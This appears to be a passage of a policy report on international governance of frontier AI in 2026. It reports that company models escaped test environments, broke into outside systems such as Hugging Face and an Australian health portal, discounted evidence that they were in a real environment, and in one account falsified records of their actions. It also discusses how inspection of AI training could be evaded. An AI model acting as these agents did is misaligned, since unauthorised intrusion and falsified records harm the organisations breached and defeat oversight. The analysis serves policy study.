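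The main international standards bodies had published 3 technical standards for AI by 2018 and 117 by mid-2024, according to the UN AI Advisory Body. These standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law or a customer requires them.

The Global Partnership on AI gave up its independence, and the summits moved away from AI safety, the subject of the first one at Bletchley. The testing network narrowed its stated purpose but continued its work. American support shrank almost everywhere outside that network. This matters more than any change of name because most of the leading developers are American.

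Governments have mostly added new arrangements beside the old ones, as Mahoney and Thelen's theory would predict, and have given little authority to any of them. The countries with the strongest AI industries also belong to different institutions. China is outside the testing network, and the United States is outside WAICO and opposed the UN panel. Both can attend the summits and the UN dialogue, but neither forum has the power to check what they do.

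Verification is missing because no international body has a right to see a frontier model, the records of its training or the data centre where it runs. This is a more basic obstacle than politics at the UN. The institutes that know how to test such a model can do so before its release only if the company agrees or the company's government compels it, and no international rule requires companies to admit foreign testers.

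## The AI incidents of 2026 and what governments did next

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems. No international body had the right to investigate. How governments react is the first real test of whether a shock in AI leads to new institutions. It is still early, only four to five months after the first disclosures, and the shock was mild compared with Chernobyl or the oil embargo.

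### Incidents and warnings

The year's first notable event came in April, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release as a precaution. The new model was much better at hacking than its predecessors, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to use in securing their software. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

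In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. Anthropic and Meta then reported that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such cases. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

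On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the company, put the chance above 10 per cent. Within days Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk called for slower development.

Another disclosure came from a government on 23 September, when Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a portal with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* dates the intrusion to June, so the public learned of it about three months later. An AI intrusion, unlike the fallout from Chernobyl, may stay unknown until the company or the victim reports it, and no international rule sets a deadline for reporting.

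### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, informally put together a joint appeal in time for the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly. Støre recalled that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed to join within ten minutes of receiving a message, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting.

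The two leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. Its 22 signatories were the president of the European Commission and 21 leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

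The signatories demanded that companies test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also demanded that governments coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and that UN members explore creating an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The first demand, a duty to test models before deployment, only partly fits the events behind it. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models broke into other systems during testing, so that duty alone would not have prevented the break-ins. A rule to prevent such accidents would have to cover how companies contain models during training and testing. The demand for shared incident reports fits better, because with such reports other governments and companies could have checked their own systems sooner.

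The third demand is the most ambitious but commits nobody to much. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding, establishes no agency and specifies no thresholds. The signatories also did not ask for a slowdown, although company leaders had done so days earlier.

Stubb said he personally preferred a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency inside the UN. He also wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of its link to the UN. Støre hoped the G7 and G20 would take up the subject, since they are more focused. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* cites Politico for both remarks and interprets Stubb's as a reference to President Trump's dislike of the UN.

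The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign the Call, as *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted the next day. Italy and Poland did not sign either. The Call remained open to other leaders. France later moved closest to it when it signed a separate declaration in November that cites the Call as groundwork.

### The Security Council session

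France held the rotating presidency of the UN Security Council in September and used it to call a ministerial meeting on AI on the 23rd. The Council had discussed AI in each of the three previous years, but according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

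Altman, Amodei and the head of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked, addressed the meeting. Altman asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and for rapid reporting of incidents. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding ways for states to assess frontier models. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of an AI incident (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). His request shows how little groundwork existed for reporting AI incidents, whereas negotiators after Chernobyl already had reporting guidelines to build on.

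The meeting ended without an agreement, and the governments' positions moved no closer. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and preferred that countries build their own expertise and share best practices. China's ambassador called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's representative said each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that talks should proceed by consensus.

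### The United States and China

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. But US and Chinese economic officials had already met in New York and talked about sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

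President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced in a fact sheet, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (a name that avoids the word "artificial", which Trump dislikes) and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. China's account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), was that they had agreed to establish both. The accounts differ on whether the dialogue already existed, but in both the channel was still only a plan. Both governments expected the next round of talks in November.

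Trump described the limits of this cooperation after Xi left. He said the United States would not put on the brakes, that it led China by at least a year, and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Fearon's bargaining model predicts this attitude in a state that is confident of winning the race. An incident channel is easier to accept because it doesn't slow either country down or require it to reveal how its best models work, and a warning may protect the country that receives it.

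The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America could not find that agreement in any written statement from the talks.

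Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the talks mentioned chips. So the firmest AI measure between the two countries that autumn was a US restriction on Chinese firms.

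It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned, or whether the incident channel works yet. A delay would not mean much, because the two governments' Board of Trade took six months to start. They agreed in May to set it up, and it first met on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. At the same pace, the incident channel would start in about March 2027.

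### The Paris declaration

On 9 November President Macron gathered about fifty participants in Paris and online to continue talks that political leaders and AI companies had begun at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the resulting declaration, as did ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) does not list Meta, Google, xAI or any Chinese developer as a signatory.

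The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. Developers would give qualified independent evaluators access and build ways to interrupt their systems, and governments would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. The signatories would also study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

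The French presidency described the declaration as the first to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. That overstates its novelty, since the Paris text cites the promises companies made in Seoul. But a shared format for results would let outsiders compare companies for the first time, and the existing network of testing institutes could help design it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

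The British and Japanese prime ministers took part, as did Sierra Leone, but none of the three countries was on the published list of signatories. Japan's prime minister stressed that states could choose different ways to monitor models. The US Treasury secretary also attended, although the United States had rejected a global regulator seven weeks earlier.

### Words, channels and bodies

| Response in 2026 | Kind | Position in early December |
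|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | Words | Open for signature; no institution, thresholds or deadline |
| Security Council session, 23 September | Words | No agreed outcome |
| US-China dialogue, September | Channel | Announced; unclear whether it met in November |
| US-China incident channel, September | Channel | Agreed; unclear whether it works |
| Paris declaration, 9 November | Words, with a promised framework and repository | Open for signature; no announced timetable or penalties |
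| Shenzhen talks, 19 November | Words | No published agreement on AI |

By early December, the incidents had not led governments to create a new organisation, announce a budget for one, or accept a binding international duty. States did sign WAICO's founding agreement in July, but China had proposed that organisation well before the incidents.

It is still early, since even the Chernobyl conventions took five months. But four and a half months after the oil embargo began, governments were about to start drafting the energy agency's treaty. An equivalent step on AI would be a group of officials instructed to draft a text by a set date. The study promised in Paris could become such an effort, but so far it is only a promise to consider one.

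### Whether the incidents caused the response

The Call lists the incidents among its reasons, saying that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Its organisers cited the attack on Hugging Face in arguing for urgency. Incident reporting also appears in nearly every response, including the US-China talks, where the two sides otherwise agreed on little. General worry about AI would probably not have led to the same specific item in so many responses.

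The timing of the Call is harder to explain by the incidents alone. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, but the Call came two months later and only 13 days after Coxon's warning. Its signatories also cited leading scientists and executives who feared that development could outpace control. The executives' warnings may have persuaded leaders more than the incidents did, but the two effects are hard to separate because the incidents made the warnings more believable.

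The diplomatic calendar mattered too. Leaders gather in New York every September, France happened to preside over the Security Council that month, and Xi's visit covered trade and Iran as well as AI. The Call, the Council session and the Washington summit all took place within five days. Some of this would have happened without the incidents. Both the American and Chinese announcements refer to the "next" round of AI talks, which suggests that the talks had already begun. The Paris meeting also followed up one held before the July disclosures.

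AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate, up from five statements four years earlier, but the incidents may not explain the increase, because ChatGPT's release and most of the AI industry's growth also fell in that interval. It is more informative to compare what the same governments wanted before and after the incidents. In 2024 states had shown little interest in an agency with powers of verification, but two years later leaders from 20 countries asked the UN to explore one. The American position hardly changed. Kratsios repeated the objection he had made to the Security Council a year earlier, although American models had since broken into other organisations' systems.

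The incidents therefore probably helped to move governments that were already worried, and gave them something concrete to ask for. The warnings and the calendar better explain why those governments acted in September. None of this was enough to change policy in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. One reason is rivalry with China, which Trump cited openly. American officials may also have regarded the incidents as failures that their own companies and agencies could fix.

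### Whether middle powers can go ahead alone

The countries behind the Call are mostly buyers of advanced AI. They have skilled officials, large markets and some AI companies, but none of them hosts the developers of the most capable models. Carney has proposed a global body for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits. The name is similar to that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired.

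There is a reasonable case for starting without the United States and China. A small group of committed states could set strict rules first and admit others later, as the Financial Action Task Force did. If the group included the European Union, it could require independent tests and prompt incident reports for access to its markets. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models caused the incidents, have already accepted outside evaluation in principle by signing the Paris declaration. Middle powers could also agree on a definition of an AI incident and train evaluators now, so that the text and staff are ready if a worse event changes minds in Washington or Beijing. In the earlier cases, the fast responses had this kind of preparation and many of the slow ones did not.

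If the 20 countries had agreed to tell one another of any serious AI incident within 72 hours, the other 19 could have checked their own health databases within days of Australia discovering the intrusion. If they had also made reporting a condition of sale, OpenAI would have had to tell them what it knew or risk losing customers. But the countries could not have inspected the training environment in the United States, confirmed that the company had fixed the fault, or learned of similar failures at a developer that does not sell to them.

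The main objection to the strategy is that a global standards body might not have much effect without American and Chinese support, a doubt shared by many analysts quoted in Reporter.gr. Market rules also have the least effect before a model is on sale, which may be the most dangerous stage. A company could withdraw from a strict market, and the US government could restrict what American companies share with foreign testers. The Financial Action Task Force is an imperfect precedent because its founders included the United States, and exclusion from American banks was costly.

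The objection is strongest against a body meant to restrain an AI race, since the 20 countries are not the ones racing. It matters less for incident reports, common tests or product rules, which are useful even if only some countries join. In practice, as Cihon and colleagues warned, governments may treat creating the body as a substitute for the harder agreement.

The United Kingdom may try to bring the two groups together. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement while the UK chairs the G20 in 2027, and its foreign secretary told the Security Council that AI would be at the centre of that presidency (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). The G20 includes the United States, China and several signatories of the Call. It created the Financial Stability Board without a treaty in 2009, but the major economies all wanted a stronger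 board then. The G20 works by consensus, so American objections to a global AI body would be just as effective there.

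## Proposed standard-setting and inspection agencies

The Call for Control asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, but it did not describe one. Since 2023, researchers and former officials have written design studies that work through how such an institution would operate. A good study can show that the parts of a design fit together, for example that the penalties would hurt the governments most likely to break the rules, or that inspectors could measure what the rules limit. But it cannot show that governments would agree to the design. The Soviet Union, for example, blocked the Baruch Plan, which was also worked out in detail.

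In 2023 Ho and colleagues described four possible international institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific agreement about opportunities and risks. A Frontier AI Collaborative, run jointly by governments and companies, would give poorer countries access to advanced systems. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and AI models they need for safety work. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The UN's scientific panel now does much of the commission's work, and WAICO plans to do some of the collaborative's, but nobody has built the governance organization.

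Ho and colleagues expected that a standard-setting and inspection agency would find it hard to keep its standards up to date with the technology, and that states might see no reason to join. Most later proposals are either for a standards body that reviews governments and leaves companies to national regulators, or for an agency whose own inspectors check companies and data centres.

### A standards body that reviews governments

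Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford University, published a plan for a standards body in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026. Trager thinks the United States and China are unlikely to accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI development soon, and designed the body to work without one.

The proposed agency would begin with a declaration by leaders or ministers, as the Financial Action Task Force did, and Trager thinks governments could set it up within months. Its members would then agree on safety standards. These might forbid models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require each state to make its companies accept outside monitoring and safety evaluations. Another standard could cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops the next generation of AI with very little human involvement. States would have to ensure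 that this happens only under strict supervision and that someone can stop it. Members would revise the standards promptly after new incidents.

Each member would write the standards into its own law, and the body would review whether it had done so. This part of the review would be easy because laws are public. For example, reviewers could check whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents by reading American laws and executive orders, without visiting any companies. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, from Slovenia's Delo, reports that no US federal law or regulation currently requires developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, although some states have such laws.

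The body would certify countries that meet the standards and flag those that do not, and its members would penalize the flagged countries through trade. Members could refuse AI products from companies whose supply chains run through badly regulated countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips, cloud computing and the most capable models to those countries. Several of Trager's examples are suppliers outside the United States and China. The Netherlands could withhold the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, Germany could withhold optical equipment, South Korea could withhold memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan could withhold chipmaking materials.

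These countries therefore have more leverage than their shortage of frontier developers suggests. But using that leverage against one of the two leading countries without the other's consent would be new. When the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China, they acted alongside the United States. If they acted against American wishes, they would put their trade and military protection at risk.

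Reviewing laws cannot reveal a secret training run, so Trager would have the body collect data from the companies that supply compute to frontier developers, and arrange for leading developers to share information with it directly. This would help, but some of the largest cloud companies, such as Google, also develop frontier models and would be reporting on themselves.

### Certification, and how it works in aviation

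Trager's plan builds on a 2023 proposal by Trager, Harack and Reuel for an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions (countries and their systems of regulation) instead of companies or models. Certified countries would bar AI imports from uncertified ones and could stop selling them specialised hardware. They suggested making both restrictions a condition of certification. A country that kept up this trade with an uncertified partner would then risk losing its own certification, so even governments with little interest in AI safety would have a reason to press their partners to become certified. The same rule would make members reluctant to list a large country as uncertified, because each of them would have to give up this trade with an important partner or lose its own certification.

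Civil aviation has used a similar method for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes safety standards for airlines, aircraft and airports, but national authorities do the licensing. Since 1999 ICAO has run compulsory audits of those authorities. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate aviation laws and regulations, enough qualified inspectors, and a working system for licensing airlines, supervising them and correcting faults. ICAO publishes the results, with a special warning for countries whose failings pose an immediate danger.

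Other governments impose the penalties, as they did on Thailand. In January 2015 ICAO auditors found serious faults in how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, ICAO published its warning in June, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating in December. Thailand replaced its aviation authority and recertified its airlines to get its flights back, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017. The audit had found the failure of supervision before it caused a major crash.

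The aviation model would be harder to copy for AI for two reasons. ICAO had been writing standards for half a century before compulsory audits began, whereas AI reviewers would audit governments against rules that might be only a few months old. Airlines also have to land in other countries, where officials can turn them away, but customers can use an AI service over the internet, and they can download a model without going through customs once its developer has published the weights. Trade restrictions would therefore work better on chips and large commercial contracts than on models.

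### Designs for an agency with inspectors

In 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body listed what an inspecting agency might do, but did not recommend creating one. Such an agency could develop safety standards, monitor AI that might threaten international peace or cause grave human rights violations, investigate reports of incidents and misuse, verify compliance, coordinate emergency responses and remedies, and promote peaceful uses of AI.

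Belfield tried to explain how governments could build such an agency, which the list does not do. The plan starts with duties under national law. Companies would notify their government before a very large training run, protect the model against theft, report how they use large data centres and share the results of safety tests. Each duty could become stricter over time. For example, companies might at first only have to give notice of a training run, but later need approval for it. An International AI Agency would then harmonise the national rules and check that states applied them. It would also promote research and access to AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy, giving countries without an AI industry a reason to join.

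Belfield wrote the plan in September 2024 and divided it into five stages. The table compares them with what has happened since.

| Stage of the plan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| National institutes test new frontier models | Several institutes do this, with the companies' consent |
| The institutes share data and methods | Their network has run joint tests and now describes its work as measurement |
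| Summits turn shared methods into agreed safeguards | Summits have moved towards investment and access |
| Monitors check compliance, starting with published documents | The OECD collects companies' own reports, and nobody is responsible for checking them |
| Auditors try out visits to data centres | No international body does this |

Progress stopped at the stage that needed political agreement. At the Seoul summit, governments planned to develop proposals on risk thresholds for the next summit, but the French hosts turned that summit to other subjects. The summits also still lack the permanent secretariat that Belfield had suggested.

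To make states comply, Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Members would first give each of these chips a unique number and enter it in a registry. Later they would add records of who holds each chip, random audits, and built-in features that support monitoring. The certification would be much like that of Trager's standards body, and Belfield regards the difference between certifying countries and monitoring individual projects as a matter of degree.

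Some critics say that states disagree too much about AI's dangers for an "IAEA for AI" to work. Belfield replied that tests of new models would produce the missing evidence. The incidents of 2026 supplied a good deal of evidence, but the Security Council still could not agree on a response.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests separate bodies for political decisions, scientific advice, standards and monitoring, joint research, and disputes, so the inspectors who accuse a state would not also judge it. In Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a group of scientists proposes an international body with a narrower role at first. It would bring together national safety authorities and ensure that states adopt a few basic measures, including model registration, and would set standards for verification later.

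The case for inspection also depends on whether the leading states would gain from restraint. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their second essay, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that the constraints can take a form that outsiders can verify and audit. The first argument depends on the second, because restraint is rational in the repeated game only if each side would discover cheating soon enough.

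Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, also want governments to act. Their *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) points out that the world has already learned to govern dangers from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. In May 2023 The Elders, a group of former leaders that includes Robinson, called for a new global structure modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, because no existing agency had both the mandate and the expertise. After the Seoul summit a year later, Robinson welcomed the commitments made by companies and governments but objected that they were still voluntary (*Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*). The OPCW is a useful precedent because its inspectors enter private chemical plants, whereas the IAEA initially dealt mainly with governments.

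### What inspectors could check

An inspector could verify that no company has started a training run above a certain size without giving notice, but not that a country's AI is safe. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) begins with this step of turning broad aims into claims that someone can check. The team, which includes Chinese and Western researchers, describes three complementary approaches: oversight by people, mathematical proof, and monitoring built into the computing infrastructure. They caution that some mechanisms are much more mature than others.

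| What to check | Possible methods | What inspectors could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Registry, sales records, random checks | Chips sold before the registry began, smuggled or made in secret |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are computing |
| Large training runs | Usage reports, coded challenges to chips | Runs below the size limit or spread over many sites |
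| Company records | Test results, security logs, interviews with staff | Work that nobody recorded, and altered logs |

josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, separates methods that a state can use alone from those that need the other side's cooperation. Satellite images and sales records belong mostly to the first group. They can show that a country has built a very large data centre, since by Belfield's estimate the biggest training runs of 2030 could use five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. To learn what the chips inside are doing, inspectors need cooperation.

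An auditor could check for undeclared training runs by sending a coded challenge to chips chosen at random. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with such a run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, so the method could suit companies that want to protect their trade secrets. It works only on chips that the auditor knows about.

Random checks can also make a large registry manageable. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing, the chance that n random checks find at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and has secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent. About 300 checks give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If the country has moved only 1,000 chips, they need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

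Belfield used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, the level in an American order that President Trump has since revoked. A developer with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022, would reach that total in about 290 days if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. If more efficient algorithms halved the computing needed, the work would take less than five months. A yearly audit might therefore come too late, and inspectors would get no warning from the registry about unregistered chips.

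Inspectors would have even more trouble with work that does not need a large training run. A developer can add dangerous abilities to a finished model with far less computing power. From the outside, AI systems doing research inside a company may look like any other use of its chips, so the standard on recursive self-improvement would be among the hardest to verify. Even an honest company's records may be unreliable. Trager reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way to falsify the records of their actions.

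How much an auditor can conclude therefore depends on their access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that developers already arrange. At the highest, auditors would check continuously, using methods that work even if the company tries to deceive them. A treaty between rivals would require this level of assurance.

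Opinions differ on how close verification technology is to being ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report led by Oxford University researchers, found that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative technical advances, although some would take years of preparation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter agreement that would rely on tracking AI chips to enforce limits on training. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but want verification technology developed faster anyway. That seems sensible, because governments can pay for this research before they agree on any rules, and without it the rules may be unenforceable.

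Nuclear test ban negotiations show how verification can limit what states agree to. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete test ban differed only on how many inspections each could make per year on the other's territory. The United States asked for seven and the Soviet Union offered three. That August they signed a narrower treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. AI negotiators might similarly settle for limits on very large data centres and leave out smaller experiments that nobody can detect.

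### A skipped test under both designs

Suppose an international standard requires outside experts to test every frontier model for its ability to help with biological weapons before release. A developer finishes training a model in January and plans to sell it from March. The test would take six weeks. The developer's government fears that a foreign competitor will reach the market first, and quietly tells the company that it may skip the test.

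The standards body may not notice that the country has exempted a model from the test, because its reviewers read the country's laws, which require the test, and give the country a good mark. They might learn of the exemption from a whistleblower or a journalist, or at the next full review, which could be years away. They would then ask the government to explain. If it promised to improve, it would probably get a deadline before the members had to agree to list the country. Customers could have been using the model for a year or more before any member restricted trade.

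The reviewers would have noticed within days if the country had never passed a testing law, but the design is poor at detecting when a government does not apply a law it has passed. An AI standards body could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to publish a signed test report before release, so that anyone could see when a report was missing.

The inspecting agency would have learned of the model when the company gave notice of the training run. Usage reports from the data centre show that training ended in January, so the agency expects a test report soon after. When none arrives by mid-February, it asks the government for one and then sends inspectors to examine the company's records. By the start of March it may have established that nobody ran the test. The government can still refuse entry or say that the model concerns national security. The agency would report this to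 its members, who could suspend deliveries of chips.

In the starting case of the repeated game, restraint survived a detection delay of at most six periods. If one period is a month, this agency would detect violations soon enough, but the standards body would not. The agency's advantage still depends on acting before March. A country that loses its supply of chips will find it harder to train its next model, but it can keep selling the one it has, and if the company publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. Inspectors would therefore need the power to delay a release while they investigate, which most existing agencies lack.

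### Speed and intrusion

A standards body could almost certainly start sooner than an inspection agency. Its founders would need a declaration, a small staff and a first set of rules, which they could change without another treaty. Belfield expects that the institutions in the inspection plan may take years or decades to build. Nuclear inspection took that long, as the intervals from 1957 to 1997 show. Belfield defends the plan by arguing that governments can take each step separately, and that every step is useful even if the next one never comes. That argument works well for shared tests but is less convincing for a chip registry, which would protect nobody if important states stayed out.

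The standards body is also much less intrusive, since it mostly reads laws. Opponents of inspection doubt that an agency could ever get the access it needs. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, from the partisan American newsletter Dossier, argues that nobody could verify a slowdown in China, because AI gives off no gases for satellites to detect and inspectors could not check companies under an authoritarian government. An agreement would therefore slow only the United States, it says. But data centres are large enough for satellites to see. The objection about inspectors is more serious, because a government that controls its companies can also help them hide things. Supporters could answer that the Soviet Union eventually accepted inspections on demand, though it took decades and a change of leadership.

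Secrecy would still be a problem under a lighter review. If China passed every law in the standard but ignored some, the standards body would take longer than the agency to find out. American officials who distrust China therefore have little reason to prefer the lighter design for anything that affects the AI race, even if they find it easier to accept at home.

### Dependence on the great powers

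Both designs will eventually need the United States and China, but the two countries' existing talks offer very little to build on. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the dialogue and incident channel announced in September have no means of verification or enforcement. It treats them as confidence-building measures like those of the Cold War, which were voluntary steps to reduce misunderstandings.

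Trager thinks both countries would probably join a standards body, especially if their trading partners did. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil to join EU members in making market access depend on tests and audits. A company might well accept tests to keep such a large market, but it is less clear that the US government would change its laws for the same reason, since it could threaten tariffs instead. Interest in joint action was growing, as more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the Call for Control by late October, up from 22 in September.

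The standards body also depends on national regulators to do nearly all the checking, and the two most important countries, the United States and China, are not well prepared. Delo reports that the main American testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, while the British institute has almost $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in the previous year, and British developers released one. China's government has ample power over its companies, but that power is divided among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the country's best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a model. A review of national regulators would therefore have to cover staff and budgets as well as laws, as ICAO's audits do.

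An inspecting agency could make up for some of these weaknesses with its own experts. But it would need more from the great powers at the start, including consent to enter their companies, and much of its budget would probably come from them. The United States or China could then weaken the agency by withholding money, without breaking the agreement.

### Capture by industry

A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it is supposed to control. Lee, in *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI*, suspects that some calls for restraint come from market leaders who want to protect their positions, since rules that raise barriers before others catch up favour the companies already ahead. A small developer may struggle to pay for an outside audit that a large one can easily afford. Dossier adds that the people who signed the industry's appeals for a slowdown would probably staff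 the committee that decides its terms.

Size limits are one way to protect small companies. Under Belfield's threshold, only developers that can afford the largest training runs would face the strictest duties, and compliance would be a small part of their costs. This works as long as the threshold keeps pace with the technology. If regulators lowered the threshold to cover cheaper models that had become dangerous, the burden would also fall on smaller developers.

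Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues for an American review agency whose decisions allies could recognise. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop providing two of its models to foreigners without a licence, and the company shut them down for everyone. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury secretary. The government did not explain its concern in detail, and it was unclear whether anyone independent had checked the researchers' claim. Rasser argues that private companies already influence such decisions, so a formal agency with safeguards would be an improvement.

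That is a good reply to people who prefer no agency, but it does not show that a new one would resist pressure. The risk also differs by design. In a standards body, companies would have the most influence when members write the rules, because few officials know enough to question companies' claims about what is feasible. Publishing drafts and objections would help. An inspection agency would be most vulnerable in its daily work, because it would depend on developers for access and compete with them for staff. An inspector who hoped to join a developer later might hesitate to offend it. Barring inspectors from joining developers for a few years after they leave would reduce the temptation, but the agency would have to pay well enough to recruit people who accepted the ban.

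## Proposed bodies to ban or jointly build the most advanced AI

Under a standards body or an inspecting agency, companies could keep building more capable models as long as they followed the rules. Some researchers doubt that any rules would make this safe once AI approaches superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. They want governments either to stop development before that point or to take it over and run it jointly.

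### A draft treaty against superintelligence

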